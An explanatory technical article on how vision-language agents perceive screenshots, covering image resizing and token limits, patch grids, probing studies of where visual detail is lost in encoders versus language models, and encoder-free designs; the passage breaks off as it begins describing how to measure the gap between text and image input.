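# Robustness of vision-language agents that rely on separate image perception models

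## How an image reaches a language model and an agent

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. In most of these models, a separate network called the vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), which the language model processes instead of the pixels. Developers also use vision-language models to run agents, which are programs that view a web page or desktop, click and type, and repeat these steps until they finish a task or give up.

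An agent built this way can make reasoning errors, like any language model. It can also fail before it starts reasoning, because the vectors may omit a decimal point or tick on which the decision depends. The agent is robust if it acts on a screenshot as reliably as on the same content in text, if harmless changes in a screen's appearance do not change its actions, and if nobody can steer it by planting something in the image. Much of this depends on how pixels reach the language model, which is easiest to follow with one screenshot and one model.

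### From pixels to visual tokens

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the full image pipeline of Gemma 4, a family of models with downloadable weights, including the resizing algorithm. A screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels, a common monitor resolution, serves as the example input here.

The software first resizes the image to fit a limit N on the number of visual tokens, the vectors that represent the image in the language model's input. The developer can set N to 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, the software computes a scale factor f = √(N × 48² ÷ (H × W)), multiplies the height and width by f, and rounds each result down to a multiple of 48. When N is 1,120, f is 1.12 and the screenshot grows to 2112 by 1200 pixels. When N is 280, f is 0.56 and the screenshot shrinks to 1056 by 576, which reduces letters 12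 pixels tall to about 6.

The software then cuts the image into patches, small squares that the encoder processes as single units. Gemma 4's patches measure 16 pixels on a side, so a 512 by 512 image gives 32 by 32 patches, or 1,024, and the enlarged screenshot gives 132 by 75, or 9,900. Each patch holds 256 pixels with three colour values apiece, 768 numbers in all. Vo's textbook on these models, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), describes how the encoder's first layer multiplies those numbers by a learned matrix to get one vector and adds information about the patch's position. The grid doesn't depend on what is on the screen, so a patch edge can cut through a digit.

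The output of that first layer passes through a stack of transformer layers, where each patch's vector takes in information from the others. A vector that at first represented a few dark strokes can come to represent part of a button. The smaller Gemma 4 models use an encoder with 150 million parameters (learned weights), and most of the larger ones use one with 550 million. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) treats roughly 400 million as representative of recent models. The Gemma Team froze the encoder's weights during the language model's pre-training, so this pre-training could not teach the encoder to keep details it had previously learned to discard. The encoder also receives the image without the user's question, so it computes the same vectors whether the task concerns the colour of the page or the last digit of an invoice number.

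Gemma 4 next merges each 3 by 3 block of patch vectors into one, reducing 9,900 vectors to 1,100 visual tokens. Each token covers 48 by 48 pixels, enough for about three short lines of small print. Gemma 3, the previous generation, compressed images more. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels.

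The vectors still have the wrong format for the language model. A connector converts them to the same dimensions as the vectors the language model uses for text, as Grootendorst explains in *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B*. The connector can be very simple. In *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), a related model for search, the encoder produces vectors of 768 numbers, one learned matrix maps them to the main model's width, and the software inserts them among the text tokens where the image occurred. Vo notes that some older designs keep the visual vectors out of the input sequence and add layers that let the text tokens use them.

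The part of an agent that processes the screen and the part that decides what to do can be developed entirely separately. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) joined the vision encoder from one company's model, Kimi K2.6, to another company's GLM 5.2 and 5.3, language models with no vision of their own. They trained only a connector of 50 million parameters and left the encoder and language models unchanged.

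As usual, the language model then predicts the next text token from all the tokens before it, which now include the visual tokens.

Text reaches the language model in far fewer steps. A tokenizer splits a string into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which in Gemma 4 has 262,000 entries, and the model looks up one stored vector for each piece. Gemma 4's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, preserves white space, and can encode unfamiliar characters as raw bytes. The amount "1,080.50" therefore always becomes the same series of tokens, which a developer can convert back into the original string. The language model may still misuse the number, but it receives every digit. In a screenshot, the same amount occupies a few hundred pixels, which are encoded in one or two visual tokens. No vocabulary table lists what a visual token means, so a developer cannot look up whether the tokens preserve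 the decimal point.

### What a size limit does to a small label

Commercial providers set their own limits on image size, and an agent often first loses visual detail because of these limits. For example, a label on a 4K desktop (3840 by 2160 pixels) might be 120 pixels wide and 16 pixels high.

According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models count one visual token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the long edge, while older models accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. OpenAI counts patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, "low" fits the image within 512 by 512 pixels, "high" allows 2,500 patches, and "original" keeps all but enormous images at full size. The service rejects anything above 30,000 patches. Applying these rules and Gemma 4's to the 4K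 desktop gives the following.

| Model and setting | Screenshot becomes | Patches or visual tokens | Height of the 16-pixel label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 3840 × 2160 | 8,160 | 16 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 4,784 | 10.7 pixels |
| Gemma 4, ceiling of 1,120 | 2112 × 1200 | 1,100 | 8.9 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 2104 × 1184 | 2,442 | 8.8 pixels |
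| Older Claude models | 1456 × 819 | 1,560 | 6.1 pixels |
| Gemma 4, ceiling of 280 | 1056 × 576 | 264 | 4.3 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 288 | 144 | 2.1 pixels |

The label shrinks in width as well as height, so the change in height alone understates the loss. It goes from 1,920 pixels to about 860 on a current Claude model and about 280 on an older one. On the older model, the label is less than two visual tokens long, and those tokens also cover whatever surrounds it. Both companies warn developers about small text, and Gemma 4's scores suggest they are right to. On InfographicVQA, a test of reading infographics, its 31-billion-parameter model scores 92.0 with a limit of 1,120 tokens and 82.8 with a limit of 280. The label calculations above assume a display that draws one interface pixel per screen pixel. Many 4K displays run at double scale, so the label starts 32 pixels tall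 and is easier to read after shrinking.

Google's *Media resolution* guide for the Gemini 4 and Gemini 3 models gives its limits in tokens without pixel sizes, so the same calculation is not possible from the guide. An image gets 1,120 tokens by default, 280 at the lowest setting and 2,240 at the highest. Google recommends the highest setting for computer use.

If the developer omits the detail setting, GPT-6 Astra keeps the 4K screenshot at full size, while GPT-5.4 shrinks it to 2048 by 1152 pixels and the label to 8.5 pixels. Switching models can therefore change the image even if the code stays the same. OpenAI multiplies the patch count by 1.2 for billing, so it bills the screenshot as 9,792 tokens at GPT-6 Astra's default and 2,765 at GPT-5.4's.

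Shrinking an image also changes the coordinates of everything in it. Claude returns click positions in the coordinates of the resized image, and the developer's software has to convert them back. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide warns that the older models resize a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to 1456 by 819, because the token limit requires a smaller image than the edge limit does, and that developers who assume 1568 by 882 will miss their targets. For example, a button 1,800 pixels from the left edge of the original sits at 1,365 in the resized image. If the software uses a width of 1,568 pixels, it converts 1,365 back to 1,671, and the agent clicks 129 pixels too far left even though the model read the screen correctly. Anthropic no longer silently resizes screenshots returned through its computer-use tools. The service rejects oversized images, so the developer must shrink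 them first.

### Four ways to connect an image to a language model

Most multimodal language models use the pipeline described so far, with the encoder built into the model, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026). All the Gemma 4 models except the 12-billion-parameter one use it, and so does Qwen 3.5, according to Grootendorst.

Some systems convert an image to text before it reaches the language model. They use a captioner, a separate model that describes the image in words, or a screen parser, which lists the text and controls it finds in a screenshot. Any language model can then make the decisions, and a developer can read exactly what it received. However, the text may omit details the language model needs. If the captioner writes "a settings page with several options enabled", the language model cannot tell which options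 were enabled unless it can ask for another look.

A stricter version replaces free description with detectors and a serializer. A detector is a network trained to find particular kinds of object and return the category and position of each. The serializer is a fixed program that writes the results as text, such as "checkbox, ticked, x=412, y=630", for a text-only model to read. The same detections always produce the same text, which makes the system easy to test. But the detector can only return categories it was trained on, so it mislabels or omits any other kind of control. Vo also points out that working from detected regions can miss the context of the whole image.

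The fourth arrangement has no separately trained encoder. Gemma 4's 12-billion-parameter model passes patches of 48 by 48 pixels into the language model through a single matrix multiplication. Inkling-Small, from Thinking Machines, passes patches of 40 by 40 pixels through a small four-layer network. Google says it chose its design for speed and simpler memory use. Gemma's matrix can lose image detail, because it turns the 6,912 colour values in each patch into 3,840 numbers, so different patches can end up as the same vector.

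A model without a separate image encoder may still process an image with little influence from the question in its early layers, even though text and pixels enter the same network together. Harwath and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B 797 photographs, each with no caption, with its own caption and with captions from other photographs, and measured how much the image vectors changed from layer to layer. The vectors barely changed through the first 12 of 48 layers. In Inkling-Small, they stayed almost fixed for 10 layers and shifted only slightly after that. In a second experiment, on questions that needed both a picture and a sound recording, the team processed text, image and audio separately through the early layers and then joined them, and accuracy did not fall. The early layers had in effect become an encoder. The photographs had short captions, and results might differ for a dense screenshot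 with a specific question, but these findings are a reason to doubt that removing the encoder also removes the problems that come with it.

Nobody outside the companies can say which arrangement the most widely used commercial models use. Gemma 4 and Inkling are documented, and Lee and colleagues were able to reuse Kimi K2.6's encoder. Anthropic and OpenAI publish patch sizes and limits for Claude and GPT-6 Astra but name no encoder. The Japanese edition of Google's image guide, *画像の理解* ("Image understanding"), describes Gemini as multimodal from the ground up, which could mean that an encoder was trained jointly with the rest of the model or that there is no encoder. Harwath and colleagues list Gemini among models with separate encoders, but they cite Google's 2023 report, published three years before Gemini 4. Patch sizes do not show whether a model has an encoder either. *How Far Are We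 from Removing the Visual Encoder?* compares a model with an encoder to a model without one, and both produce one visual token for every 32 by 32 pixels. Blaming a closed model's mistake on "the encoder" is therefore a guess that only tests of the model's behaviour can support.

### The agent's loop

A language model by itself only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and tracks the task's progress. The harness runs a loop of reasoning, acting and observing without a person guiding each step.

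Suppose a user asks an agent to switch on emailed receipts in an online shop. The harness takes a screenshot of the settings page and sends it to the model with the request and a record of earlier steps. The model responds with an action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates. The harness converts the coordinates, performs the click, waits for the page to settle and takes a new screenshot, which is the model's only evidence of what the click did.

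Misreadings of images can accumulate over an agent's run, unlike when a person asks one question about one picture. If each of 20 steps carried an independent 2 percent chance of a harmful misreading, about a third of all runs would contain at least one. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and agents sometimes notice and recover. Long runs also hit limits that short tests miss. Anthropic applies a stricter size limit once a request holds more than 20 images, including earlier screenshots that the harness sends again, and advises keeping both width and height within 3,000 pixels. A harness that sends its 4K screenshots as ordinary images could work for 20 steps and get an error on the next.

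### One checkbox, four observations

The harness can capture something other than a picture. The agent has just ticked a checkbox labelled "Email me receipts" on the settings page, which also has a Save button lower down.

A screenshot shows a checkbox as a small square with a tick in it and words to its right. It also shows whether the box looks greyed out and whether a pop-up covers it. *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's advice to web developers by Kulikowski and More, lists size, colour and closeness as cues that help an agent judge which elements matter and which belong together. A screenshot cannot show what a click will do. It is also the only one of the four observations that passes through the image pipeline. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K desktop is 6 pixels wide when it reaches an older Claude model.

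The DOM, or Document Object Model, is the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. The checkbox is an element such as `<input type="checkbox" id="receipts">`, and `<label for="receipts">` gives its exact wording and links that wording to the box. The HTML `checked` attribute records whether the box was ticked at the start, while the browser keeps the current state in a separate property. A harness that copies the page's HTML after the click can therefore give the model an unticked box. The DOM is also long. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of running a commercial browser agent, shows a single text field, "Total Weight (kg)", that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML.

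The accessibility tree is a condensed version of the page that browsers build for screen readers. It lists each element's role, name and state, so the checkbox becomes roughly `checkbox "Email me receipts" checked`. Vardanyan's text field takes up only two lines. The tree's quality depends on the site's developer, who can make a plain `<div>` look and work like a checkbox without declaring it as one. The tree may then contain the label's text but no checkbox. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons in well-known form builders, and trees that didn't show which elements were on top of others, so an agent could try to click a box behind an open dialog. Applications such as Google Sheets and Figma draw most of their interface on a canvas, a blank area that a program paints, so individual items there appear in neither the DOM nor the tree.

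Harnesses often combine these sources. One common method takes the positions of clickable elements from the DOM and draws numbered boxes on the screenshot, so the model can answer "click 5" instead of giving coordinates. Vardanyan reports that this works on simple pages but fails on elements like date pickers, where the numbers overlap.

Program state is the data behind the interface, such as the `email_receipts` field in the shop's database. The agent has ticked the box but not pressed Save, so the field still reads `false` even though the screenshot and the accessibility tree both show the box as ticked. A harness can read program state as exact text through a database query, a file or a programming interface. Often it has no such access because the data is on someone else's server, and the agent has to infer from the page whether the change went through.

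## Locating where visual detail is lost

Suppose the agent on the settings page reports that "Email me receipts" is unticked when the screenshot plainly shows a tick. The vision encoder may have produced nearly the same vectors it would produce for an empty box, leaving the language model without usable information about the tick. Alternatively, the vectors may have encoded the tick and the language model answered wrongly anyway. The two failures look identical from the agent's output, but a larger screenshot or a better encoder can fix the first and may not help with the second.

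### Training a probe

A probe is a small model trained on another model's internal vectors to test what information they contain. To test the checkbox, a developer would collect several thousand screenshots, half of them with the box ticked, run them through the encoder without changing its weights, and save the vectors of the patches that cover the box. The developer would then train a probe to predict "ticked" or "unticked" from those vectors, run it on new screenshots, and ask the full model about the same ones. If the probe is right 99 percent of the time and the full model 70 percent, the encoder nearly always preserved the information about the tick, and the loss came later. If both score 70 percent, the encoder is the most likely source of the loss.

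A simple probe can miss information that is present, so a poor result on the encoder's output only suggests that the encoder lost the detail. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) used linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, to recognise objects in greyscale images. In two open models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, the probes did poorly on the encoder's output and better on vectors from later layers. Those layers receive the image only through the encoder, so the encoder had probably kept the information in a form that these probes could not extract.

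High scores can mislead too. A probe may learn a shortcut, such as a "Saved" banner that appears whenever the box is ticked. Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, guards against this by replacing the images with plain grey and checking that the probe's score drops to near chance. A harder problem is that the probe trains on thousands of labelled examples of one narrow task, while the language model gets a question and an image. A high score therefore shows that the information can be recovered with training, but not that a language model without that training could have used it.

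Probing also requires access to the vectors, so outside developers cannot do it with Claude, GPT or Gemini models.

### Coloured grids

In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 512 by 512 pixel images of grids with randomly coloured cells. They told the model which number stood for each colour and asked it to transcribe the grid as a matrix of numbers. Because the colours are random, the model can't infer a cell's colour from general knowledge or from neighbouring cells. The table gives the percentage of three-colour grids that each commercial model transcribed perfectly, with the percentage of correct cells in parentheses. Guessing would get about 33 percent of cells right.

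| Model | 6 × 6 | 9 × 9 | 12 × 12 | 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.3 (99.9) | 0 (65.6) | 0 (41.5) | 0 (33.7) | 0 (0) |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 (100) | 97.3 (100) | 94.3 (100) | 0 (64.4) | 0 (34.1) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 99.0 (100) | 97.3 (100) | 69.7 (99.2) | 0 (87.8) | 0 (38.5) |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 47.3 (84.3) | 0 (35.0) |

Larger grids are less likely to be transcribed perfectly even if the error rate per cell stays the same, so the first number in each pair exaggerates how suddenly the models fail. Gemini-3-Flash still gets 99.2 percent of cells right at 12 by 12, although three grids in ten contain a mistake. GPT-5-mini's accuracy per cell does drop sharply, from almost no errors at 36 cells to a third of the cells wrong at 81.

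The scores at 32 by 32 are less reliable. The team capped answers at 2,048 tokens, roughly the length of 1,024 numbers and their commas, so some answers may have been cut short. GPT-5-mini got 0 percent of cells right, which is worse than guessing and probably means that the scoring program could not extract a complete grid from its output.

Two open models did worse than most of the commercial ones. InternVL3.5-8B transcribed 62 percent of 6 by 6 grids perfectly, but no 9 by 9 grids. Qwen3-VL-8B got 71 percent of cells right at 6 by 6. At 12 by 12, both models were barely better than guessing.

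Zhang and colleagues then trained probes on the two models' encoders with 8,000 labelled grids and tested them on 10,000 others. At 32 by 32, the InternVL probe got every cell of every test grid right. The Qwen probe got 96.2 percent of grids perfect, so only a few cells in every hundred thousand were wrong. The encoders had therefore kept 1,024 cells in recoverable form, even though the full models could not write out 144. At 48 by 48, the InternVL probe still recovered 98.8 percent of cells and the Qwen probe 72.3 percent.

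The full models' mistakes suggest that the models lose their place while writing. In both open models, accuracy falls towards the right of the grid and then towards the bottom, the order in which they write the matrix. GPT-5.2's errors at 20 by 20 form horizontal stripes. Going from three colours to ten lowered the Qwen probe's score at 48 by 48 from 72.3 to 54.4 percent of cells, as expected for a harder task, but raised the full model's score at 6 by 6 from 69.6 to 82.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a varied grid offers more landmarks that help the model find the cell it should write next.

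This experiment cannot attribute all of the loss to the language model. The probes used the encoder's vectors before they reached the connector, which in Qwen merges each 2 by 2 block of patch vectors into one. Some of the loss could happen there, and a second probe after the connector would show how much. The instructions also told the models to return only the matrix, with no reasoning, and an agent that can crop the image and work through it a few rows at a time might do much better. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro are well behind GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so the grid sizes in the table don't show where today's models fail.

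### Patch edges and blind spots

The encoder also loses detail, and where it does so depends on the patch grid. A 32 by 32 grid puts one cell in each 16-pixel patch, and the probes score better on it than on slightly smaller or larger grids whose cells straddle patch edges. Scores peak again at 48 by 48, where each 2 by 2 block of patches holds 3 by 3 cells.

Probes consistently recover cells inside a patch best, then cells that touch a patch edge, and cells that cross edges in both directions worst. This order explains an apparent exception to the pattern, in which the probes do worse at 64 by 64 than at 62 by 62 or 65 by 65. At 64 by 64, each patch holds four cells, and all of them touch a patch edge. At the other two sizes, patch edges cut some cells in two, but other cells lie wholly inside a patch, away from its edges, and raise the average.

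For an agent, this means that scrolling a page by 8 pixels can split a small checkbox across two patches. Zhang and colleagues tested only grids, and their two probes worked well on cells of 16 pixels or more, so the effect probably matters for very small details, or for larger ones after the software has shrunk the screenshot.

Both encoders also have blind spots, places in the image where the probe does badly regardless of grid size or number of colours. Some of Qwen's blind spots were already present in SigLIP2, the encoder its developers started from, and multimodal training did not remove them.

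### Larger models

Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B use the same type of encoder and have the same probe scores, but the larger model gets 62.4 percent of cells right on a 12 by 12 grid, against about 35 percent for the smaller. The gain must come mostly from the language model. A larger encoder, however, did not preserve more detail. The 2-billion and 4-billion versions use a smaller encoder, which keeps 81.6 percent of cells on a 48 by 48 grid, against 72.3 percent for the larger encoder.

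In InternVL3.5, by contrast, the 38-billion-parameter version replaces an encoder of 300 million parameters with one of 6 billion, which raises the probe's score at 64 by 64 from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. But the full model's score at 12 by 12 falls from 46.2 percent of cells in the 14-billion version to 39.6 percent in the 38-billion version. Zhang and colleagues point to a similar drop in InternVL's own published results on interfaces. Between the same two models, accuracy on ScreenSpot, a test of locating controls in screenshots, falls from 87.5 to 81.0 percent, and success on a set of web tasks falls from 12.3 to 7.1 percent. Someone choosing a model for an agent therefore can't assume that one with a bigger encoder will read screens better.

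Evidence also conflicts on whether joint training with a language model improves an encoder. *Grid2Matrix* found that it does. At 32 by 32, the probe recovered 75.4 percent of cells from the original SigLIP2 encoder and 100 percent from Qwen's trained version. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found the opposite for LLaVA-OneVision, another open model. The original encoder beat the trained one on six tasks, such as outlining objects and matching points between pictures. The tasks differ, and training on documents and charts may make an encoder better at grids but worse at outlines in photographs. Liu and colleagues also took their vectors after the connector, while *Grid2Matrix* took them before it, so the connector may account for part of the disagreement.

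### Weak encoders, and how far a language model can make up for them

The view that the encoder is the bottleneck goes back to *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), a study of CLIP, the encoder in most open models of the time. CLIP was trained to match photographs to their captions, which did little to preserve details that captions leave out. *Eyes Wide Shut?* searched large image collections for pairs with almost identical representations in CLIP (a similarity above 0.95) but distinct ones in DINOv2, an encoder trained without any text (below 0.6). The team used 150 such pairs to write 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7 percent correctly. Most models scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and even the best, GPT-4V and Gemini, scored far below people.

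The team sorted the failures into nine kinds and tested larger CLIP-type encoders on them. Larger encoders did better on two kinds, colour and the state of an object, but didn't solve the other seven. Text was among the hardest, and the best encoder matched only 4 of 15 pairs of images to their descriptions. Models built on CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP itself, and for two of these models the correlation with CLIP's performance was above 0.7.

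These models are now outdated, and a correlation does not show that the encoder caused the errors. But developers still blame standard encoders for losing visual detail. *Penguin-VL* (2026) argues that CLIP-style training suppresses fine detail and reports better results from an encoder that started out as a text-only language model. *DAVE* (2025) says standard encoders lack the structural and spatial information that documents and web agents need, and *From Pixels to Words* (2026) says these encoders discard texture and local geometry. All three papers present a replacement, which gave their developers a reason to describe standard encoders harshly.

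A language model can make up for some weaknesses in an image encoder's output. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the vectors for part of an animal or person, such as a cat's ear, could be identified as that part in LLaVA-type models built on CLIP. The test used 2,840 regions in 567 photographs. The team then stopped each region's patches from taking in information from the rest of the image, first in the language model, then in the encoder, and then in both.

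Cutting the region off in the language model alone made little difference, so the encoder had normally already done the processing needed for identification. Identification collapsed when the team cut the region off in both, but when they cut it off only in the encoder, the language model made up for most of the loss. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found a similar pattern when it added noise, blur and snow to photographs and compared performance at the encoder, after the connector and in the final answers. The final answers were the most robust overall, although in one family of models the connector's output was more robust.

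In Takishita and colleagues' experiment, the language model restored context. The pixels of the ear still went through the encoder, and the language model could use the cat around the ear to work out what they were. The last digit of an invoice number has no such context, so if the encoder loses it, the language model can only guess. A guess based on what usually appears on invoices may look plausible.

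### Evidence that arrives and goes unused

Most recent work finds more problems after the encoder than in it. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often errors arise after the encoder. They asked two open 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. For each wrong answer, they probed the visual tokens inside the language model for the object and its correct attribute. They found both in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

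The probe makes mistakes, so the team also calculated a minimum for the share of errors in which the evidence was present. They added noise to the object in each image, which raises the share of cases in which the probe finds nothing. They assumed that this share is no higher than it would be for vectors that actually lack the evidence. Let m be the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing, and n the same share after the noise is added. Then the evidence was missing in at most m/n of the errors and present in at least 1 − m/n. For LLaVA, m is 15.6 percent, and the published minimum of 77.5 percent implies that n was about 69 percent. For Qwen, the minimum is 61.0 percent.

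In a further test, the team made the language model give more weight to the visual tokens of the relevant object. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12 percent of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, although about three-quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained. The share of errors that start in the encoder could be much higher for screenshots, because a detail such as a decimal point fills only a small part of one patch, while a red traffic light in the test material fills many.

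Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured models' use of the image more directly, by blurring the part that a question is about and recording how much the output probabilities changed. The change was measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after blurring, which is zero if they are identical. Across six open models and three sets of questions, the divergence was below 0.05, or almost no change, in between 40 and 97 percent of cases. Different models tended to be insensitive to blurring on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40.

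Zhang then took 83 cases in which blurring the image had barely changed Qwen3-VL-8B's output. Probes on the six models' own encoders distinguished the blurred image from the clear one 72 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet blurring changed the models' most likely next token in only 2 to 11 percent of cases. Qwen3-VL's low figure is expected because Zhang selected cases where its output barely changed, so the results for the other five models are more informative.

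A probe may detect blur without recovering the detail it covers, so this is weaker evidence than Veikherman and colleagues'. Insensitive answers are also not always wrong. On questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL erred in 10.5 percent of the least sensitive fifth of cases and in none of the most sensitive fifth. On the questions from *Eyes Wide Shut?* the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15 percent in the least sensitive fifth and 25 percent in the most sensitive.

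Even with a closed model, a developer can test whether an agent's answer depends on a particular visual detail. For example, if the agent reports that a checkbox is ticked, the developer can use the DOM to locate the box, paint over it in the screenshot and ask again. If the agent still reports that the box is ticked, its answer did not depend on the box. The developer can also enlarge a crop of the screenshot. If the model reads a value correctly from the crop but not from the full screenshot, shrinking the screenshot is a likely cause of the error. But a crop also removes everything else on the page, so the model could be doing better because it has less to search through.

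#### Where in the language model the signal stops

*Seen but Unsaid* traced the signal through the language model on a task in which the model must pick which of four candidate locations in one image matches a location marked in another. Zhaoning Zhang placed one probe on the visual tokens and another at the position in the sequence from which the model predicts its answer. Zhang also corrected for any bias towards a particular answer letter, because such a bias can make a model appear to contain information that its answers don't reflect.

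When the matching shapes were exact copies, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41 percent of the time, while the probe at the answer position was correct 64 percent of the time. Correcting for the model's preference for certain answer letters did not close the gap. The result of the comparison had reached the answer position, but the output did not use it. On photographs, where the model had to match things like the same part of two different animals, it scored 43.8 percent and the probe at the answer position did no better, but a probe on the visual tokens scored 16.3 points higher than the answer-position probe. Here the information was in the language model but did not reach the answer position.

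Zhang also removed and amplified the signal that the answer-position probe relied on, both for the exact copies and for a set of matching points in photographs. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. A probe can therefore find a correct answer in a model's internal vectors even when that answer doesn't affect the output. Changing the vectors and measuring the effect on the output gives better evidence that the model uses the information than probing alone. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) did this with vectors copied from another image. The answers shifted towards that other image when the vectors were copied into early and middle layers, and less reliably when they were copied into layers near the end.

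The photograph problem was repairable. Zhang retrained a small set of attention heads, the components that let one token take in information from others. These heads contain 0.02 percent of the model's parameters, and retraining them raised accuracy by 25 to 28 points. An agent that compares screenshots from before and after a click faces the same kind of task, though nobody in this work tested screenshots.

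#### Recognising something too late

Timing can matter as well. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of well-known things and asked factual questions about them, such as which country a glacier is in. Even when counting only cases where the model had named the thing correctly, 11 of 14 models answered fewer questions correctly from the picture than they, or the language models inside them, did from the name as text. LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy fell from 44 percent with the name to 28 percent with the picture.

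Language models look up facts about a name in their early layers. In the LLaVA models, the thing in the picture became recognisable only in middle to late layers, after the lookup should have happened. Copying the early-layer results from the text-only model into the LLaVA models recovered 35 percent of the lost answers on average, compared with 16 percent when the results were copied to random positions. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised things early and lost little or nothing.

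Asking the models to reason in writing before answering also helped, raising Pixtral-Large from 56 to 71 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28 to 43 percent, presumably because once a model has written the name, it can look it up as text. For an agent, this suggests asking for an icon's name or a field's value before asking what to do about it. However, *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) found that written reasoning often weakened the immediate effect of encoded positions on answers about location, while prompts that referred the model back to the image preserved it.

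The same gap between having information and using it appears for depth in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and for text shown as an image in *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026). A model can also read a value on the screen correctly and then drop it because the page's text contradicts it.

### Models without a separate encoder

Feeding pixels straight into the language model made reading worse in the best comparison so far, so it does not appear to solve both problems, that encoders discard detail and that language models fail to use what is left. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trained models from scratch on the same data with the same total computation and changed only how images enter. The scores below are for models built on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model.

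| Design | All visual questions (%) | Reading text and charts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder, trained with the language model | 44.4 | 38.2 |
| No encoder | 39.0 | 25.2 |
| No encoder, language model widened by 0.4 billion parameters | 38.6 | 29.3 |
| No encoder, 0.4 billion vision-only parameters in layers 1–8 | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| No encoder, 0.4 billion vision-only parameters in layers 21–28 | 35.1 | 23.3 |

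Removing the encoder lowered the score on text and charts, the category closest to an agent's work, by 13 points. Adding the same number of parameters to the language model didn't make up for the loss, but reserving them for visual tokens did, as long as they were in the first layers. So the model seems to need an early part that processes only images, and that part can be inside the language model. It also doesn't need to be trained beforehand. An encoder trained from scratch together with the language model did as well as one trained in advance, and Kimi K3 already uses a jointly trained encoder.

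At every size from 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, the model without an encoder needed about three times the computation to match the one with an encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* also found models without an encoder behind on every topic it measured, but their error fell faster as training grew. It predicts that they will catch up at around 6 × 10²¹ operations of training, a tiny fraction of what a leading model receives, though interfaces, text recognition and captions will take considerably longer than science questions and charts.

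Brown and colleagues' largest runs used 2.9 × 10²² operations, beyond the predicted crossing point, and models with an encoder still did better. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because those runs trained fairly small models on a great deal of data, and *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* predicts a later crossing under such conditions. That paper also measured how well models predict text, whereas Brown and colleagues mainly scored answers to questions. It kept the encoder the same size while the language model grew, which may have limited the encoder-based models. For agents, the two studies' findings differ less than their headlines suggest, since both found that removing the encoder hurts the reading of screens and text most or longest.

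Brown and colleagues also worked at low resolutions, 224 by 224 pixels in training and 448 by 448 for the questions, far below that of a screenshot. Resolution may change the result, since a four-layer input network like Inkling's did badly on small images but matched the encoder when it compressed 640-by-640-pixel images into the same number of visual tokens. Thinking Machines has nonetheless gone back to an encoder, with 292 million parameters, in Inkling 2 Small.

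All of this concerns accuracy on clean images. There appears to be no published comparison of models with and without encoders under blur, rescaling or deliberate manipulation. Existing robustness studies compare encoders with each other. For example, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested several specially hardened encoders in LLaVA on increasingly blurred images. With one encoder, the model described a table with a vase of flowers at the mildest blur, but a room with a window two steps later. It is unknown whether a model that takes in raw patches would have kept describing the vase at stronger blur.

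## Measuring the gap between text and image input

Measuring how much accuracy a model loses when content arrives as an image takes only the model's answers, so a developer can do it with closed models too. The developer asks the same questions twice, once with the content as text and once with it as an image, and subtracts:

text-image gap = score on text − score on images

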